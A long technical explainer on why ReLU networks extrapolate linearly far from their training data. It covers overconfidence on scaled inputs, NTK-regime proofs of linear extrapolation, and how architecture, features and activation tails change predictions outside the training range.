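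The size of the cone depends on the number of units. Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, studied layers with random weights and as many units as inputs. If each weight is as likely to be positive as negative and there are no biases, each unit has a probability of 1/2 of being off for any given input. For n independent units, the probability that all of them are off is 2⁻ⁿ, which is 1 in 8 for three units, 1 in 1,024 for ten, and about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for a hundred. The cone always exists, but in a layer of ordinary width a random direction almost never falls inside it.

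Depth makes the exception more common, since any layer can switch off completely and block the input. Rister and Rubin find that an input gets through k layers of n units each with probability (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵏ. With 100 layers of ten units each, about 9% of inputs are blocked. This matters only in narrow networks, and a skip connection prevents it by carrying a layer's input past the dead units.

A first layer with more units than inputs may also have a cone of this kind. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues, 2023) draws on a classical theorem by Thomas Cover. If a large layer with random Gaussian weights has fewer than two units per input, some direction switches off all the units with high probability. For images of 784 pixels, a random layer of 1,400 units almost certainly has such a direction, although on average these make up less than 10⁻⁴²⁰ of all directions.

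Above two units per input, some units typically stay on in every direction, but they may be few. In *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, Xie (2026) derived a formula for the smallest number of units on in any direction. Up to about 6.7 units per input, there is a direction in which fewer units are on than there are inputs, so different input points can produce the same layer output. This loss of information doesn't by itself make two classes tie. In a network with one hidden layer and random output weights, with probability one, two rows of V are identical only if no unit is on.

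Trained weights are not random, so these probabilities are only a guide to real networks. Ulmer and Cinà trained a small classifier on two crescent-shaped clusters of points in a plane and found that V had at least one zero entry at 6.3% of the points they plotted, all in a single outer region. V was therefore entirely zero at no more than 6.3% of the plotted points.

A network with a narrow, fully connected first layer therefore always violates the condition. Hein and colleagues make an exception for constant outputs, and it could cover this case if it includes outputs that are constant in only one region. It is safer to rely on their other remark, that a violation invalidates the theorem only for points in the region where it occurs. In wide networks with random weights, such regions cover a negligible share of directions.

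### How far trained networks have to go

The theorem guarantees that a suitable factor α exists, but α could be extremely large. Hein and colleagues therefore measured it on four normally trained networks. One was a small convolutional network for handwritten digits (MNIST), and the other three were residual networks for house numbers (SVHN) and for photographs in 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). For each image of uniform random noise, they searched for the smallest α of at least 1 that brought confidence to 99.9%, and they took the median over 10,000 trials.

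| Training data | Classes | Median factor |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 10 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 9.9 |

Scaling up the images eventually made predictions overconfident in every case, even in networks trained to give low confidence on noise. For the digit network, half of the noise images reached this point after being brightened by at most 50%. The house-number network needed much more scaling. With ten classes, 99.9% confidence requires the top score to exceed the runner-up by between 6.9 and 9.1. Dividing that lead by the house-number network's median scaling factor gives an average of only about 0.25 to 0.32 for each multiple of the original image.

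These factors are small enough for the theorem to matter at finite distances, though most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. The factors are also medians, so half of the trials needed larger ones. The 10,000 trials covered only a limited set of directions around uniform grey, and the factors may be quite different elsewhere. When pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, almost every noise image lies at an angle of about 30 degrees to a plain grey image and about 41 degrees to any other noise image, whereas two random directions in a space of this size are nearly perpendicular.

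## Linear extrapolation proved for trained wide networks

The lemma of Hein and colleagues covers every ReLU network, trained or not, but it doesn't give the distance at which the output becomes linear. Xu and colleagues proved that, in wide networks with one hidden layer trained on a squared loss, the slope along a ray comes within ε of its limit at a distance proportional to 1/ε. Rocha and colleagues point out that the lemma concerns what the architecture can represent, while the theorem concerns what gradient descent converges to.

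### Why counting regions is not enough

The last bend on a ray can lie arbitrarily far out, and it tends to be farther out in wider networks. For example, a hidden layer might have N units whose weights and biases are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. On a ray with direction v, a unit with weights w and bias b has its bend at t = −b/(w·v). The probability that the bend lies beyond distance t is arctan(1/t)/π, or about 3.2% at t = 10, so about 32 units in a layer of 1,000 bend beyond that distance. The median position of the last bend is roughly 0.46N, which is 459 for 1,000 units and 4,590 for 10,000.

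An infinitely wide network has infinitely many regions and no last bend, so the lemma does not apply. But distant bends are rare and small. A unit that bends at distance t has w·v = −b/t, so the slope of its output changes by only |b|/t there. A wide network can therefore be nearly straight long before its last bend. To show that this is still true after training, we need to know which function gradient descent finds.

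### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose a network with output f(x) takes one step of gradient descent on a single training example (x₁, y₁), with the squared loss ½(f(x₁) − y₁)². Let ∇f(x) be the list of derivatives of the output at x with respect to every weight and bias. A step of size η changes the weights by −η(f(x₁) − y₁)∇f(x₁). To first order, the output at any other input x then changes by

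−η(f(x₁) − y₁)·K(x, x₁),  where K(x, x₁) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x₁).

The function K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. K(x, x₁) measures how strongly a correction at x₁ changes the output at x. If it is zero, training on x₁ does not change the output at x.

In an ordinary network, K changes during training because the derivatives depend on the weights. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) reviews earlier results showing that, as the width tends to infinity, K converges to a fixed function that depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights. K then stays constant throughout training, because a very wide network with N hidden units can fit its data by changing each weight by an amount of order 1/√N. With changes this small, the units stay on or off for almost the same inputs as before training, and the output is effectively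 linear in the weights.

This holds exactly in the NTK regime, the idealised setting where the network is infinitely wide, its initial weights are random and suitably scaled, and gradient descent takes infinitesimal steps.

For one hidden layer of ReLUs we can write the derivatives down. Append a constant 1 to each input, so that x̂ = (x, 1) and the last entry of each unit's weights w serves as its bias. The derivative with respect to a unit's output weight is proportional to w·x̂ if the unit is on and zero otherwise. The derivatives with respect to its incoming weights are proportional to x̂ if the unit is on and zero otherwise. Each random w thus contributes two features of the input,

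x̂·m(x) and (w·x̂)·m(x),

where m(x) is 1 if w·x̂ ≥ 0 and 0 if not. Xu and colleagues show that these features, taken over infinitely many Gaussian draws of w, reproduce the kernel. We can call the whole infinite list φ(x), so that K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′).

### Kernel regression and the smallest fit

Training to convergence in the NTK regime gives the same function as kernel regression, a much older method that predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples:

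f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ).

The weights αᵢ solve the n linear equations f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, one for each training input. The solution is unique as long as no two of the extended inputs are parallel. The appended 1 keeps distinct inputs from being parallel. For example, the inputs 1 and 2 lie on the same ray, but (1, 1) and (2, 1) do not.

The proof needs a second description of the same function, as the minimum-norm solution, which is the exact fit β·φ(x) with the shortest β. Infinitely many choices of β fit the data, because there are infinitely many features and only n examples. Gradient descent from β = 0 only adds multiples of the training features φ(xᵢ), so it ends at β = Σαᵢφ(xᵢ). Any other exact fit is β + δ, where δ·φ(xᵢ) = 0 for every i. This makes δ perpendicular to β, so by Pythagoras β + δ has squared length |β|² + |δ|² and is longer than the β that gradient descent finds.

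*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states that, for any finite training window, infinitely many processes agree on the window to any fixed tolerance and disagree arbitrarily outside it. The data therefore leave the continuation open, and training picks one by the minimum-norm rule, which does not refer to inputs outside the window.

### The theorem and its proof

Under the assumptions above, Xu and colleagues prove that for every direction v there is a slope s such that

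f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → s·h as t → ∞, for every step h > 0.

The average slope over the step differs from s by at most a constant divided by t.

The proof follows the features of a single unit from tv to (t + h)v. Let m(t) record whether the unit is on at tv, and let x̂ be the extended input at the outer point, ((t + h)v, 1). The feature x̂·m changes by

x̂·(m(t + h) − m(t)) + (hv, 0)·m(t).

One part comes from a unit that switches between the two points, and the other from the growth of a unit that was already on. The feature (w·x̂)·m splits in the same way. Let β_w and γ_w be the coefficients that β assigns to the two features of w. Dividing by h and averaging over all w gives four terms.

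| Source of the change | Term, averaged over w | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, incoming weights | β_w·(v, 0)·m(t) | A constant |
| Growth, output weights | γ_w·(w·(v, 0))·m(t) | A constant |
| Switching, incoming weights | β_w·(x̂/h)·(m(t + h) − m(t)) | 0 |
| Switching, output weights | γ_w·(w·x̂/h)·(m(t + h) − m(t)) | 0 |

The growth terms depend on t only through m(t), which is the sign of w·(tv, 1). When t is large, the appended 1 has little effect, so almost every unit has the same state at (tv, 1) as at (tv, 0). The angle between these two vectors is arctan(1/t). Two half-spaces whose normals meet at an angle θ disagree on a fraction θ/π of all directions, so the share of units whose state differs is arctan(1/t)/π, which is less than 1/(πt). Xu and colleagues write the angle as arctan(C/t), which also covers an appended constant other than 1. The same share of units will bend at some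 larger t.

The switching terms shrink as t grows, even though x̂/h has a length of about (t + h)/h, which grows without limit. The fraction of units that switch shrinks faster than the vector grows, because the angle between (tv, 1) and ((t + h)v, 1) is at most h/(t(t + h)). Multiplying the length by this bound gives 1/t.

These estimates need one more step. Xu and colleagues say only that the coefficients are finite constants. An infinite family of finite numbers can still be unbounded, and the largest ones could sit exactly in the shrinking wedge of directions where the states disagree. The minimum-norm solution rules this out. Because β is a combination of training features,

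β_w = Σαᵢx̂ᵢ·m(xᵢ),  γ_w = Σαᵢ(w·x̂ᵢ)·m(xᵢ),

and the length of β_w is at most B = Σ|αᵢ||x̂ᵢ|, whatever w is. The number γ_w is at most B|w|, which is unbounded but harmless. The wedge depends only on the direction of w, and the length of a Gaussian vector is independent of its direction, so averaging replaces |w|² by d + 1 for inputs with d features. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, writes the coefficients out in this form.

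The distance at which the theorem guarantees nearly linear behavior depends on the constant B, which varies with the training data. For a single training point x = 1 with label 1, B is 0.35. For two points at 1 and 1.1 with labels 1 and −1, it is 79, because the function needs large, nearly cancelling weights to change so fast. The rate is 1/t in both cases, but the distance needed to guarantee the same closeness to linear is about 225 times as great in the second.

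### The slope, again without the biases

Replacing m(t) with its limit in the growth terms gives the trained function evaluated at (v, 0), which is the direction v with a 0 in place of the appended 1. The bias-free rule for finite networks therefore also holds at infinite width.

It also leads to a shorter proof. Multiplying an extended input by a positive number t multiplies the kernel by t. If F is the trained function on extended inputs, then f(tv) = t·F(v, 1/t), and f(tv)/t tends to F(v, 0). The kernel is smooth except where its two inputs are parallel, and (v, 0) is never parallel to a training input (xᵢ, 1), so we can expand F in powers of 1/t:

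f(tv) = t·F(v, 0) + constant + O(1/t).

The slope of the O(1/t) remainder is O(1/t²). The leading errors in the growth and switching terms cancel, so the network's output approaches a straight line faster than the theorem guarantees.

### One training point

The smallest example has one input, one training point x = 1 and the label y = 1. We need the kernel in closed form, which *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019) gives for one hidden layer and which *A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) restates. Up to a constant factor, it is

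K(x, x′) = |x̂||x̂′|·κ(u),  κ(u) = (2/π)·u·(π − arccos u) + (1/π)·√(1 − u²),

where u is the cosine of the angle between x̂ and x̂′.

The training input becomes (1, 1), which has length √2. Its kernel value with itself is 2·κ(1) = 4, so α = 1/4. For any other x, let θ be the angle between (x, 1) and (1, 1). Then

f(x) = [2(x + 1)(π − θ) + |x − 1|]/(4π).

At x = 1 the angle is zero and the formula gives 1, as it must. Far to the right, (x, 1) points almost along the axis, so θ tends to π/4 and the slope tends to 3/8 + 1/(4π), or about 0.455. Far to the left, θ tends to 3π/4 and the slope tends to 1/8 − 1/(4π), or about 0.045. The prediction therefore approaches the line 0.4546(x + 1) on the right and 0.0454(x + 1) on the left.

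| x | Prediction | Final line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −4.495 | −4.497 | 0.002 |
| −10 | −0.392 | −0.409 | 0.016 |
| −2 | 0.040 | −0.045 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 1.426 | 1.364 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 5.016 | 5.000 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 45.914 | 45.912 | 0.002 |

The gap is close to 1/(2π|x|) in both directions. At x = 10 the local slope is already 0.4531, within 0.4% of its limit.

A constant prediction of 1, or a line of any slope through this training point, would fit it equally well, so the growth comes entirely from the kernel. Training changes only the units that are on at x = 1. Three eighths of all units are on both at x = 1 and far to the right, while one eighth are on both at x = 1 and far to the left, so the correction at x = 1 changes the prediction much more on the far right than on the far left.

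*A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* also disputes a claim it attributes to Bietti and Mairal, that the kernel can change infinitely fast next to a training input. The example supports the objection, because the prediction has a kink at x = 1 but its slope is finite on both sides, 0.58 just to the left and 0.42 just to the right.

Kernel regression gives the average prediction of trained networks over random initial weights. A single network also keeps part of its random initial function, which also grows along rays. If incoming and output weights are standard normal and the output is scaled by the factor √(2/N) that produces this kernel, the right-hand slope of one trained network has a normal distribution with mean 0.455 and standard deviation 0.66. All such networks become straight, but about a quarter of them slope downwards to the right.

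### How straight are ordinary trained networks?

Xu and colleagues tested the prediction on networks of ordinary size. They trained networks on more than 2,000 combinations of data set and settings, with two or four layers, 64 to 512 units per layer, learning rates from 0.001 to 0.05, two initialisation schemes and two optimisers. The targets were quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value functions of one, two or eight inputs. For each trained network, they drew 5,000 random directions and recorded about 100 outputs along each, starting at the edge of the training range and ending ten times its radius beyond that edge. They then fitted a straight line to the outputs in each direction.

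They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the predictions that the line accounts for. They report in the main text that R² was always above 0.99, but in the appendix that it was above 0.99 for more than 96% of the results. The appendix figure is safer because the appendix describes the experiment in detail.

An R² of 0.99 is less demanding than it sounds. Between 1 and 11, a straight-line fit has an R² of 0.956 for an exact parabola and 0.982 for a square-root curve, so both fall below the threshold. But the fit reaches 0.990 for a function whose slope rises from 0.8 to 1.2 halfway along. The experiment therefore rules out networks that keep following a curved target, but still allows appreciable bends.

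Even so, the trained networks, many of which were neither shallow nor especially wide, were close to straight within about ten training radii, which region counting does not show. By comparison, a layer of 512 units with randomly drawn weights like those above would typically have its last bend at a distance of about 235.

In a smaller test, Ziomek and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two layers of 128 units on a sine wave, a line and a parabola, using five random seeds for each. Every fit again continued in a straight line outside the training range, typically following the local trend at the edge of that range.

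That last observation is only a tendency. For the two points at 1 and 1.1 with labels 1 and −1, the kernel solution falls by an average of 20 per unit between the points. It falls by 3.0 per unit just beyond 1.1 and by 2.4 per unit far to the right. The final slope is a weighted sum over all training points, and the trend at the edge has no special role in it.

### A curved exception near the origin

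The theorem concerns distance from the origin, which can differ from distance from the data. Kim moves all the training inputs far away in one direction and evaluates the network near the origin. The test input can then be arbitrarily far from the data, yet the prediction there is curved. Kim concludes that the network extrapolates quadratically, with all derivatives after the second equal to zero.

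We can check this with one training point at x = −T and the label 1. For large T, the kernel solution near the origin is approximately

f(x) ≈ (1/(2T))·[1/π − x + (2/π)·x·arctan x].

The expansion x·arctan x = x² − x⁴/3 + … contains the quadratic term Kim finds, but also a nonzero fourth-order term. That term comes from the derivatives of the Gaussian density of the weights, which the proof omits. "Quadratic" is therefore correct to leading order. Keeping only the quadratic term overstates the curved part by about 0.3% at x = 0.1 and by 27% at x = 1.

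The curvature near the origin and the straightness farther out both come from where the units bend. On any line through the origin, half of all units bend within a distance of 1 from it. Over a short stretch these bends are spread almost evenly, so the slope changes at an almost constant rate and the curve is nearly a parabola. In the NTK regime the bends stay where the initial weights put them, so moving the data away from the origin doesn't move them.

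If the label is fixed, the factor 1/(2T) makes the whole prediction near the origin, including its curvature, shrink towards zero as the data move farther away. The curvature remains visible only if the labels grow with the distance, as they do for a linear target.

### Deeper networks and other activations

The proof by Xu and colleagues covers one hidden layer, and they say only that it could potentially extend to more. The scaling argument shows that it does, at least for networks with biases in the first layer alone. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) sets out the recursion that builds the kernel of a deeper ReLU network from that of a shallower one:

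Kₙ = Σₙ + 2·Kₙ₋₁·Σ̇ₙ.

Here Σₙ is the average product of two inputs' activations in layer n, and Σ̇ₙ is proportional to the probability that a random unit in that layer is active for both. For ReLU, multiplying one input by t multiplies Σₙ by t and leaves Σ̇ₙ unchanged, so if Kₙ₋₁ grows in proportion to t, Kₙ does too. Growth along a ray is therefore linear at every depth, and depth affects only the slope.

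Ziomek and colleagues prove a more general result about growth (Theorem 3.1). It covers fully connected networks of any depth whose activation satisfies φ(λz) = λⁿφ(z) for every λ > 0, with n > 0.5. ReLU and leaky ReLU have n = 1, and squared ReLU has n = 2. For every such network, there is a finite training set such that the output after training on it, averaged over initial weights, is unbounded.

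The proof shows that with L hidden layers and an activation that grows like the nth power of its input, the kernel grows like the input's length to the power n^L. For ReLU this power is 1 at any depth. For a squared ReLU with three hidden layers it is 8, so doubling the length of a distant input multiplies the kernel by about 256. The limiting growth is strictly positive whenever the angle between the kernel's two inputs is below 90 degrees. One training point with a non-zero label is therefore enough to prove the theorem, because the prediction is then a multiple of a single kernel, which grows along the ray through that point.

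With more training points, the growth can cancel, so Ziomek and colleagues overstate the result when they describe all the functions such a kernel can produce as growing without bound. For example, if the training inputs −1, 0 and 1 have the labels 1, 1.4104 and 1, the contributions to the slope in the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel cancel in both directions, and the prediction levels off at 2/3 on each side. The theorem is therefore limited to the existence of a training set with unbounded growth. The cancellation requires one exact label, and changing that label slightly restores the growth. Adding layer normalisation bounds the kernel, and therefore the output, for every training set.

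### Outside the NTK regime

Each assumption in the theorem limits how well it applies to networks in use. The theorem assumes squared loss because training ends at kernel regression only for that loss. With cross-entropy, a classifier that already labels all its training examples correctly can always lower the loss by scaling up its logits, so the weights have no finite end point. The theorem therefore does not directly apply to the image classifiers that Hein and colleagues tested, although their lemma does.

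Infinite width is the larger restriction. In the NTK regime the features never change, whereas practical networks learn features by shifting their units to fit the data. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) compares the two in problems where one optimisation is nested inside another. Networks with small initial weights learned features and reached a lower test loss, while networks with large initial weights stayed in the NTK regime and levelled off at a higher one. The kernel therefore tends to underestimate how well a network can learn, but test loss does not measure how the slope changes far from the training data.

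A moving kernel can still help explain an individual prediction. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) tracks the gradients throughout training instead of fixing them at the start. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the gradient features did not clearly separate the digits 0 to 4 at initialisation. The trained network performed poorly on printed digits, and its accuracy fell further as the inputs differed more from the training data. The paper's explanation is that unfamiliar inputs fall outside the directions that training populated and receive only weak or ambiguous corrections.

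Corrections made at training examples cannot have only a weak effect on inputs far along a ray, because the ReLU kernel grows in proportion to distance and the effect of every correction grows with it. The weak-effect explanation may well hold for printed digits, which have ordinary pixel values and differ from handwritten digits in shape rather than magnitude.

The region argument still guarantees that a finite network that has learned features eventually follows a straight line, but the 1/t rate no longer follows. The proof of that rate requires weights that stay spread like a Gaussian, with bends not concentrated at any particular distance. Feature learning can move bends together, and a few large, badly placed units could make a trained network turn sharply well outside its data. The R² results suggest this is uncommon in small regression problems. It appears to be an open question what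 rate, if any, replaces 1/t for networks that learn features.

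## When a straight line is the correct continuation

A ReLU network can stay accurate far from its training data only if the target, the true function behind the labels, also becomes nearly straight along every ray. The slope may differ between directions, so the target need not be linear overall. For example, the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the inputs, is not linear, but along the ray tv it equals t times the L1 norm of v. Quadratic, square-root and cosine functions keep bending, so a ReLU network must eventually depart from them.

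### Errors by target

Xu and colleagues checked this on the regression networks whose straightness they had measured. In the runs with cube-shaped data, each input feature lay within 0.5 or 1 of zero during training and within 2, 5 or 10 of zero during testing. They kept the version of each network that performed best on fresh data from the training range, so the selection did not favour good extrapolation. They measured error as the mean absolute percentage error, the average of |true − predicted| / |true|.

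The networks extrapolated linear targets well under many training settings, and the L1 norm well under suitable ones. They generally failed on the quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. Xu and colleagues plot the spread of errors for each target on a logarithmic axis from 0.001 to 1,000 but don't report averages. For a sense of scale, suppose a network fits its target perfectly up to x = 1 and then follows the tangent at that point.

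| Target | Error at x = 2 | Error at x = 5 | Error at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or absolute value | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Square root | 6% | 34% | 74% |
| Quadratic (x²) | 25% | 64% | 81% |

As x grows, the percentage error approaches 100% for the quadratic and increases without limit for the square root. The tangent to cos(2πx) at x = 1 is flat, so the prediction is right at every whole number and wrong by 200% halfway between. The percentage error has no upper bound near the zeros of the cosine, so it is a poor measure for that target.

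The test ranges also include the training range. With one feature, half of all inputs between −2 and 2 lie between −1 and 1, so the average error understates the extrapolation error. With eight features, only 1 in 256 inputs falls within the training range.

Even when the target continues in a straight line outside the training data, a network extrapolates correctly only if training finds the right slopes. In one plot for the L1 norm, a network continues |x| correctly on both sides, while another network with different hyperparameters (settings such as width and learning rate) does not.

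### Fixing a linear target with 2d examples

Xu and colleagues prove that a small set of examples can be enough for a ReLU network to learn a linear target. Let the target be c·x, where x has d features and c is a list of d coefficients. Their Lemma 1 shows that a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained in the NTK regime, learns c·x exactly at every distance if the training inputs include an orthogonal basis (d mutually perpendicular vectors) and the negatives of those vectors.

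Xu and colleagues prove this with Lagrange multipliers, but the kernel formula from the previous section gives a shorter proof. Their proof leaves out the constant 1 appended to each input, so it covers networks without biases. The kernel is then |x||x′|·κ(u), where u is the cosine of the angle between x and x′. The formula for κ gives κ(u) − κ(−u) = 2u, and therefore

K(x, b) − K(x, −b) = 2x·b.

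Subtracting the kernel at −b from the kernel at b cancels their curved parts, for the same reason that ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Since the vectors b form a basis, some weighted sum of these differences equals c·x. That sum fits all the labels and uses only kernels at training points, so it is the kernel regression solution. Adding more examples of the same target doesn't change the solution, because it already fits them. The vectors don't have to be perpendicular, as long as none is a linear combination of the others.

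Xu and colleagues also tested the lemma numerically on 100 randomly rotated training sets of this kind. Kernel regression gave zero test error to machine precision. They warn that this result depends on a particular implementation of the kernel, because other implementations use different settings.

The cancellation fails in networks with biases, because the opposite of an extended input (b, 1) is (−b, −1), which no real input can produce. With biases and the two examples 1 and −1, labelled 1 and −1, the kernel solution predicts 6.43 at x = 10 instead of 10, and its slope tends to 0.595. However many examples we add between −1 and 1, the final slope stays below 0.62, because a function with a flatter tail fits them equally well and has a smaller norm. Moving the two examples out to 10 and −10 raises the slope to 0.96, since the appended 1 is then small compared with the inputs. The lemma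 therefore approximates networks with biases well only if the training inputs are large on the scale of those biases.

### Covering every direction

Theorem 2 replaces the chosen points with a random sample. It requires the training distribution's support to contain a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, such as a cube or the surface of a sphere around the origin. The trained function then converges in probability to the linear target at every input as the number of examples grows.

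The condition makes sense for a network without biases, because its output scales with its input. One correct value on a ray determines the output along the whole ray, so the network only has to interpolate between directions. With biases, the output no longer scales this way, and the example with inputs between −1 and 1 is a counterexample to the theorem even though those inputs cover both directions.

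The proof divides the sample into batches of 2d examples. Each batch has some chance of lying close to a set that satisfies the lemma, so the probability that every batch misses falls exponentially with the number of batches. But that chance can be tiny, since with 32 features a random direction has a probability below 10⁻²⁴ of lying within 10 degrees of a given one. Xu and colleagues nevertheless got small errors with 32 features and 10,000 examples, probably because random directions in 32 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with u typically around 0.18 in size. For such small u, κ(u) is close to 1/π + u, so the kernel acts almost like linear regression.

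### What positive inputs leave open

A network with one input, one hidden layer and no biases always computes

f(x) = p·ReLU(x) + q·ReLU(−x),

however many units it has. Suppose all its training inputs are positive and the labels follow y = x. Training sets p to 1. The units that contribute to q are off for every example, so q keeps its random initial value. The target x needs q = −1, while |x| needs q = 1, and positive inputs cannot tell the two apart. Averaged over initial weights, q is zero and the prediction at −10 is 0.

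An ordinary linear regression through the origin would get −10 right from a single example because it has one slope for both sides, whereas the ReLU network has to learn two. Biases only partly link the two slopes, by letting some units be active at both positive and negative inputs. In the earlier example with one training point at x = 1, the final slopes were 0.455 on the right and 0.045 on the left.

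Xu and colleagues ran the same test in up to 32 dimensions. The targets were linear, the training features were within 5 or 10 of zero, and the test features were within 20 or 50. In some runs they fixed the first feature at 0.1, and in others they kept one or more features all positive or all negative. Errors were small when the data covered all directions and much larger when they did not. If all 32 features are positive, the data cover only 1/2³² of all directions, or about one in 4.3 billion.

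Linear regression could still recover the target exactly from positive features, because the labels contain no noise. The network fails there because of its flexibility. Holding a feature constant, however, removes information that a regression with an intercept would also need.

Xu and colleagues suggest that this also helps explain why spurious correlations hurt extrapolation. If camels appear only in deserts in the training images, some combinations of features are missing, and the network may be wrong on those combinations even if a simple rule fits all the images.

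### Building the nonlinearity in

Most interesting targets are not linear. Xu and colleagues propose building the nonlinear steps of a task into the architecture or the input features, so the trained parts only need to learn linear steps. They call this linear algorithmic alignment and test it on graph neural networks, which process data made up of nodes joined by edges. These networks apply the same small ReLU network to each node and its neighbours, then pool the results.

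One task was to find the maximum degree of a graph, the largest number of edges at any node. The training graphs had 20 to 30 nodes and the test graphs 50 to 100. A network that pooled the nodes by summing had an error of 6.5% within the training range and 70.6% outside it. Taking the maximum instead of the sum reduced both errors to 0.0%. For shortest paths, replacing sums with minima reduced the error outside the training range from 43.8% to 0.0%.

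Xu and colleagues attribute the failure of summing to linear extrapolation, but their proof relies on the false claim that a maximum cannot be composed of piecewise linear functions. ReLU units can compute a maximum exactly, as in max pooling. The failure has a simpler explanation when all nodes carry the same feature, as in one of their set-ups. The neighbour step then gives each node a multiple of its degree, and the sum over nodes is a multiple of the number of edges. A path and a star with five nodes each have four edges but maximum degrees of 2 and 4, so a summing network of any size cannot distinguish them. Its low error within the training range must come from a correlation between edge count and maximum degree.

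The choice of training graphs also matters. In a second comparison, networks were trained on one type of graph at a time and tested on larger random graphs.

| Training graphs | Error with maximum | Error with sum |
|---|---|---|
| Paths | 94.5% | 97.2% |
| 4-regular (four edges at every node) | 12.5% | 78.3% |
| Ladders | 11.0% | 86.9% |
| Cycles | 6.4% | 90.2% |
| Expanders (dense random graphs) | 0.1% | 91.1% |
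| Complete graphs | 0.1% | 107.2% |
| Trees | 0.0% | 3,099.6% |
| Mixed random graphs | 0.0% | 79.5% |

Xu and colleagues prove that a simple network with a maximum learns the task exactly in the NTK regime if the training graphs vary enough in four quantities: the largest degree, the smallest degree, and each of these multiplied by the number of nodes that have it. Paths, cycles, ladders and 4-regular graphs fail this condition. Complete graphs also fail it, because all the nodes in a complete graph have the same degree, although Xu and colleagues count them among the successes the theorem predicts. In the theorem's setting, the smallest-norm fit to complete graphs would predict the average of the largest and smallest degrees. The trained network did far better than that, for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

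The gravity experiment is a cleaner test of the idea, because the architecture stays the same and only the inputs change. The network predicts the velocities of three bodies one time step ahead from their masses, positions and velocities. In the second version, each pair of bodies also gets the feature

m·(x′ − x)/|x′ − x|³,

where x and x′ are the positions of the two bodies and m is the mass of the one at x′. This feature follows from the original inputs, so it adds no information, but the new velocity is a linear function of it and the old velocity.

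| Test data | Original features | Added feature |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar range | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Unseen masses | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| Unseen distances | 11.0% | 1.5% |

The training distances were at least 30 metres, and the unseen ones were 1 to 20 metres. Gravity is 900 times stronger at 1 metre than at 30, so the original network had to extend a steep curve, whereas the improved one only had to extend a line.

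### Does the remedy presuppose the answer?

The added feature is Newton's law of gravitation without its constant, so supplying it leaves the network little to learn. Choosing a maximum to compute a maximum degree also supplies a large part of the answer. Xu and colleagues concede that finding the right nonlinearity often takes domain knowledge or an extensive search over models. They also suggest learning useful features from unlabelled data, as the language model BERT does. This works without a formula but requires data from beyond the labelled range.

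More generally, Dakhmouche and Gorji note that the training data alone don't determine the continuation, so they consider only functions with explicit formulas and prefer those that satisfy simpler differential equations. They argue that neural networks extrapolate badly because their building blocks are too alike, and they support this with a proposition about models whose building blocks all satisfy the same linear differential equation. For any such model and any distance M, some smooth function nearly fits the data but differs from every function the model can produce by more than M somewhere.

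The straight tails of a ReLU network fit this description, since they all satisfy y″ = 0. But any physical model of fixed linear form also fits it. A quadratic formula cannot match a cubic, but it is still the right model for a falling stone. So a model's inability to match some functions is weak evidence that it will fail on the ones we care about. More varied building blocks would allow more continuations without showing which one is correct.

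Their experiment supports this. They replaced a standard network with a combination of subnetworks of different depths, using sigmoid activations rather than ReLU. The mean squared error outside the training range fell from 1.172 to 0.082 for a sine wave, but rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076 for tanh, a curve that levels off as a sigmoid does. On electricity data, the error fell from 15.0 to 11.5 over the shortest forecast window, but only from 12.2 to 12.0 over the longest.

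A less demanding approach gives the network several kinds of nonlinearity and lets training choose among them. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, report that such architectures beat standard ReLU networks and transformers at extrapolating polynomials and learning physical laws. Their theory, which treats all variables as strings of bits, relies on a preference for simple functions. On a single task, that preference never favours recovering the hidden variables behind the data over a direct solution, but with enough suitable tasks it can. The designer no longer has to know the formula, but the approach still requires a nonlinearity that continues correctly and training data that lead the network to use it.

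## How saturating, periodic and local activations behave far away

Far along a ray, almost every unit in a network's first layer receives a very large positive or negative number. The unit's output then depends on the activation's tails, the shape of the function at large inputs. ReLU's negative tail is flat, while its positive tail rises linearly and makes the scores grow. Activations with other tails lead to different confidence far from the data.

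The smallest example is a classifier with two classes, one input x and a single unit with activation φ, whose logit gap is 4φ(x).

| Activation φ(x) | Gap at x = 1 | Gap at x = 10 | Confidence as x grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(x) | 3.05 | 4.00 | Levels off at 0.982 |
| GELU, xΦ(x) | 3.37 | 40.0 | Tends to 1 |
| SwiGLU with equal inputs, x²/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | 2.92 | 400 | Tends to 1, faster |
| sin(x) | 3.37 | −2.18 | Swings between 0.5 and 0.982 |
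| Snake, x + sin²(x) | 6.83 | 41.2 | Tends to 1 |
| Gaussian, e^(−x²) | 1.47 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴³ | Tends to 0.5 |

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and a negative gap favours the second class.

### Saturating activations freeze the confidence

Tanh rises from −1 to 1 and the sigmoid from 0 to 1, levelling off at each end. Ziyin and colleagues prove that a tanh network of any fixed depth and width levels off too. For every direction v, the output at tv tends to a constant vector as t tends to infinity, and the constant depends only on v.

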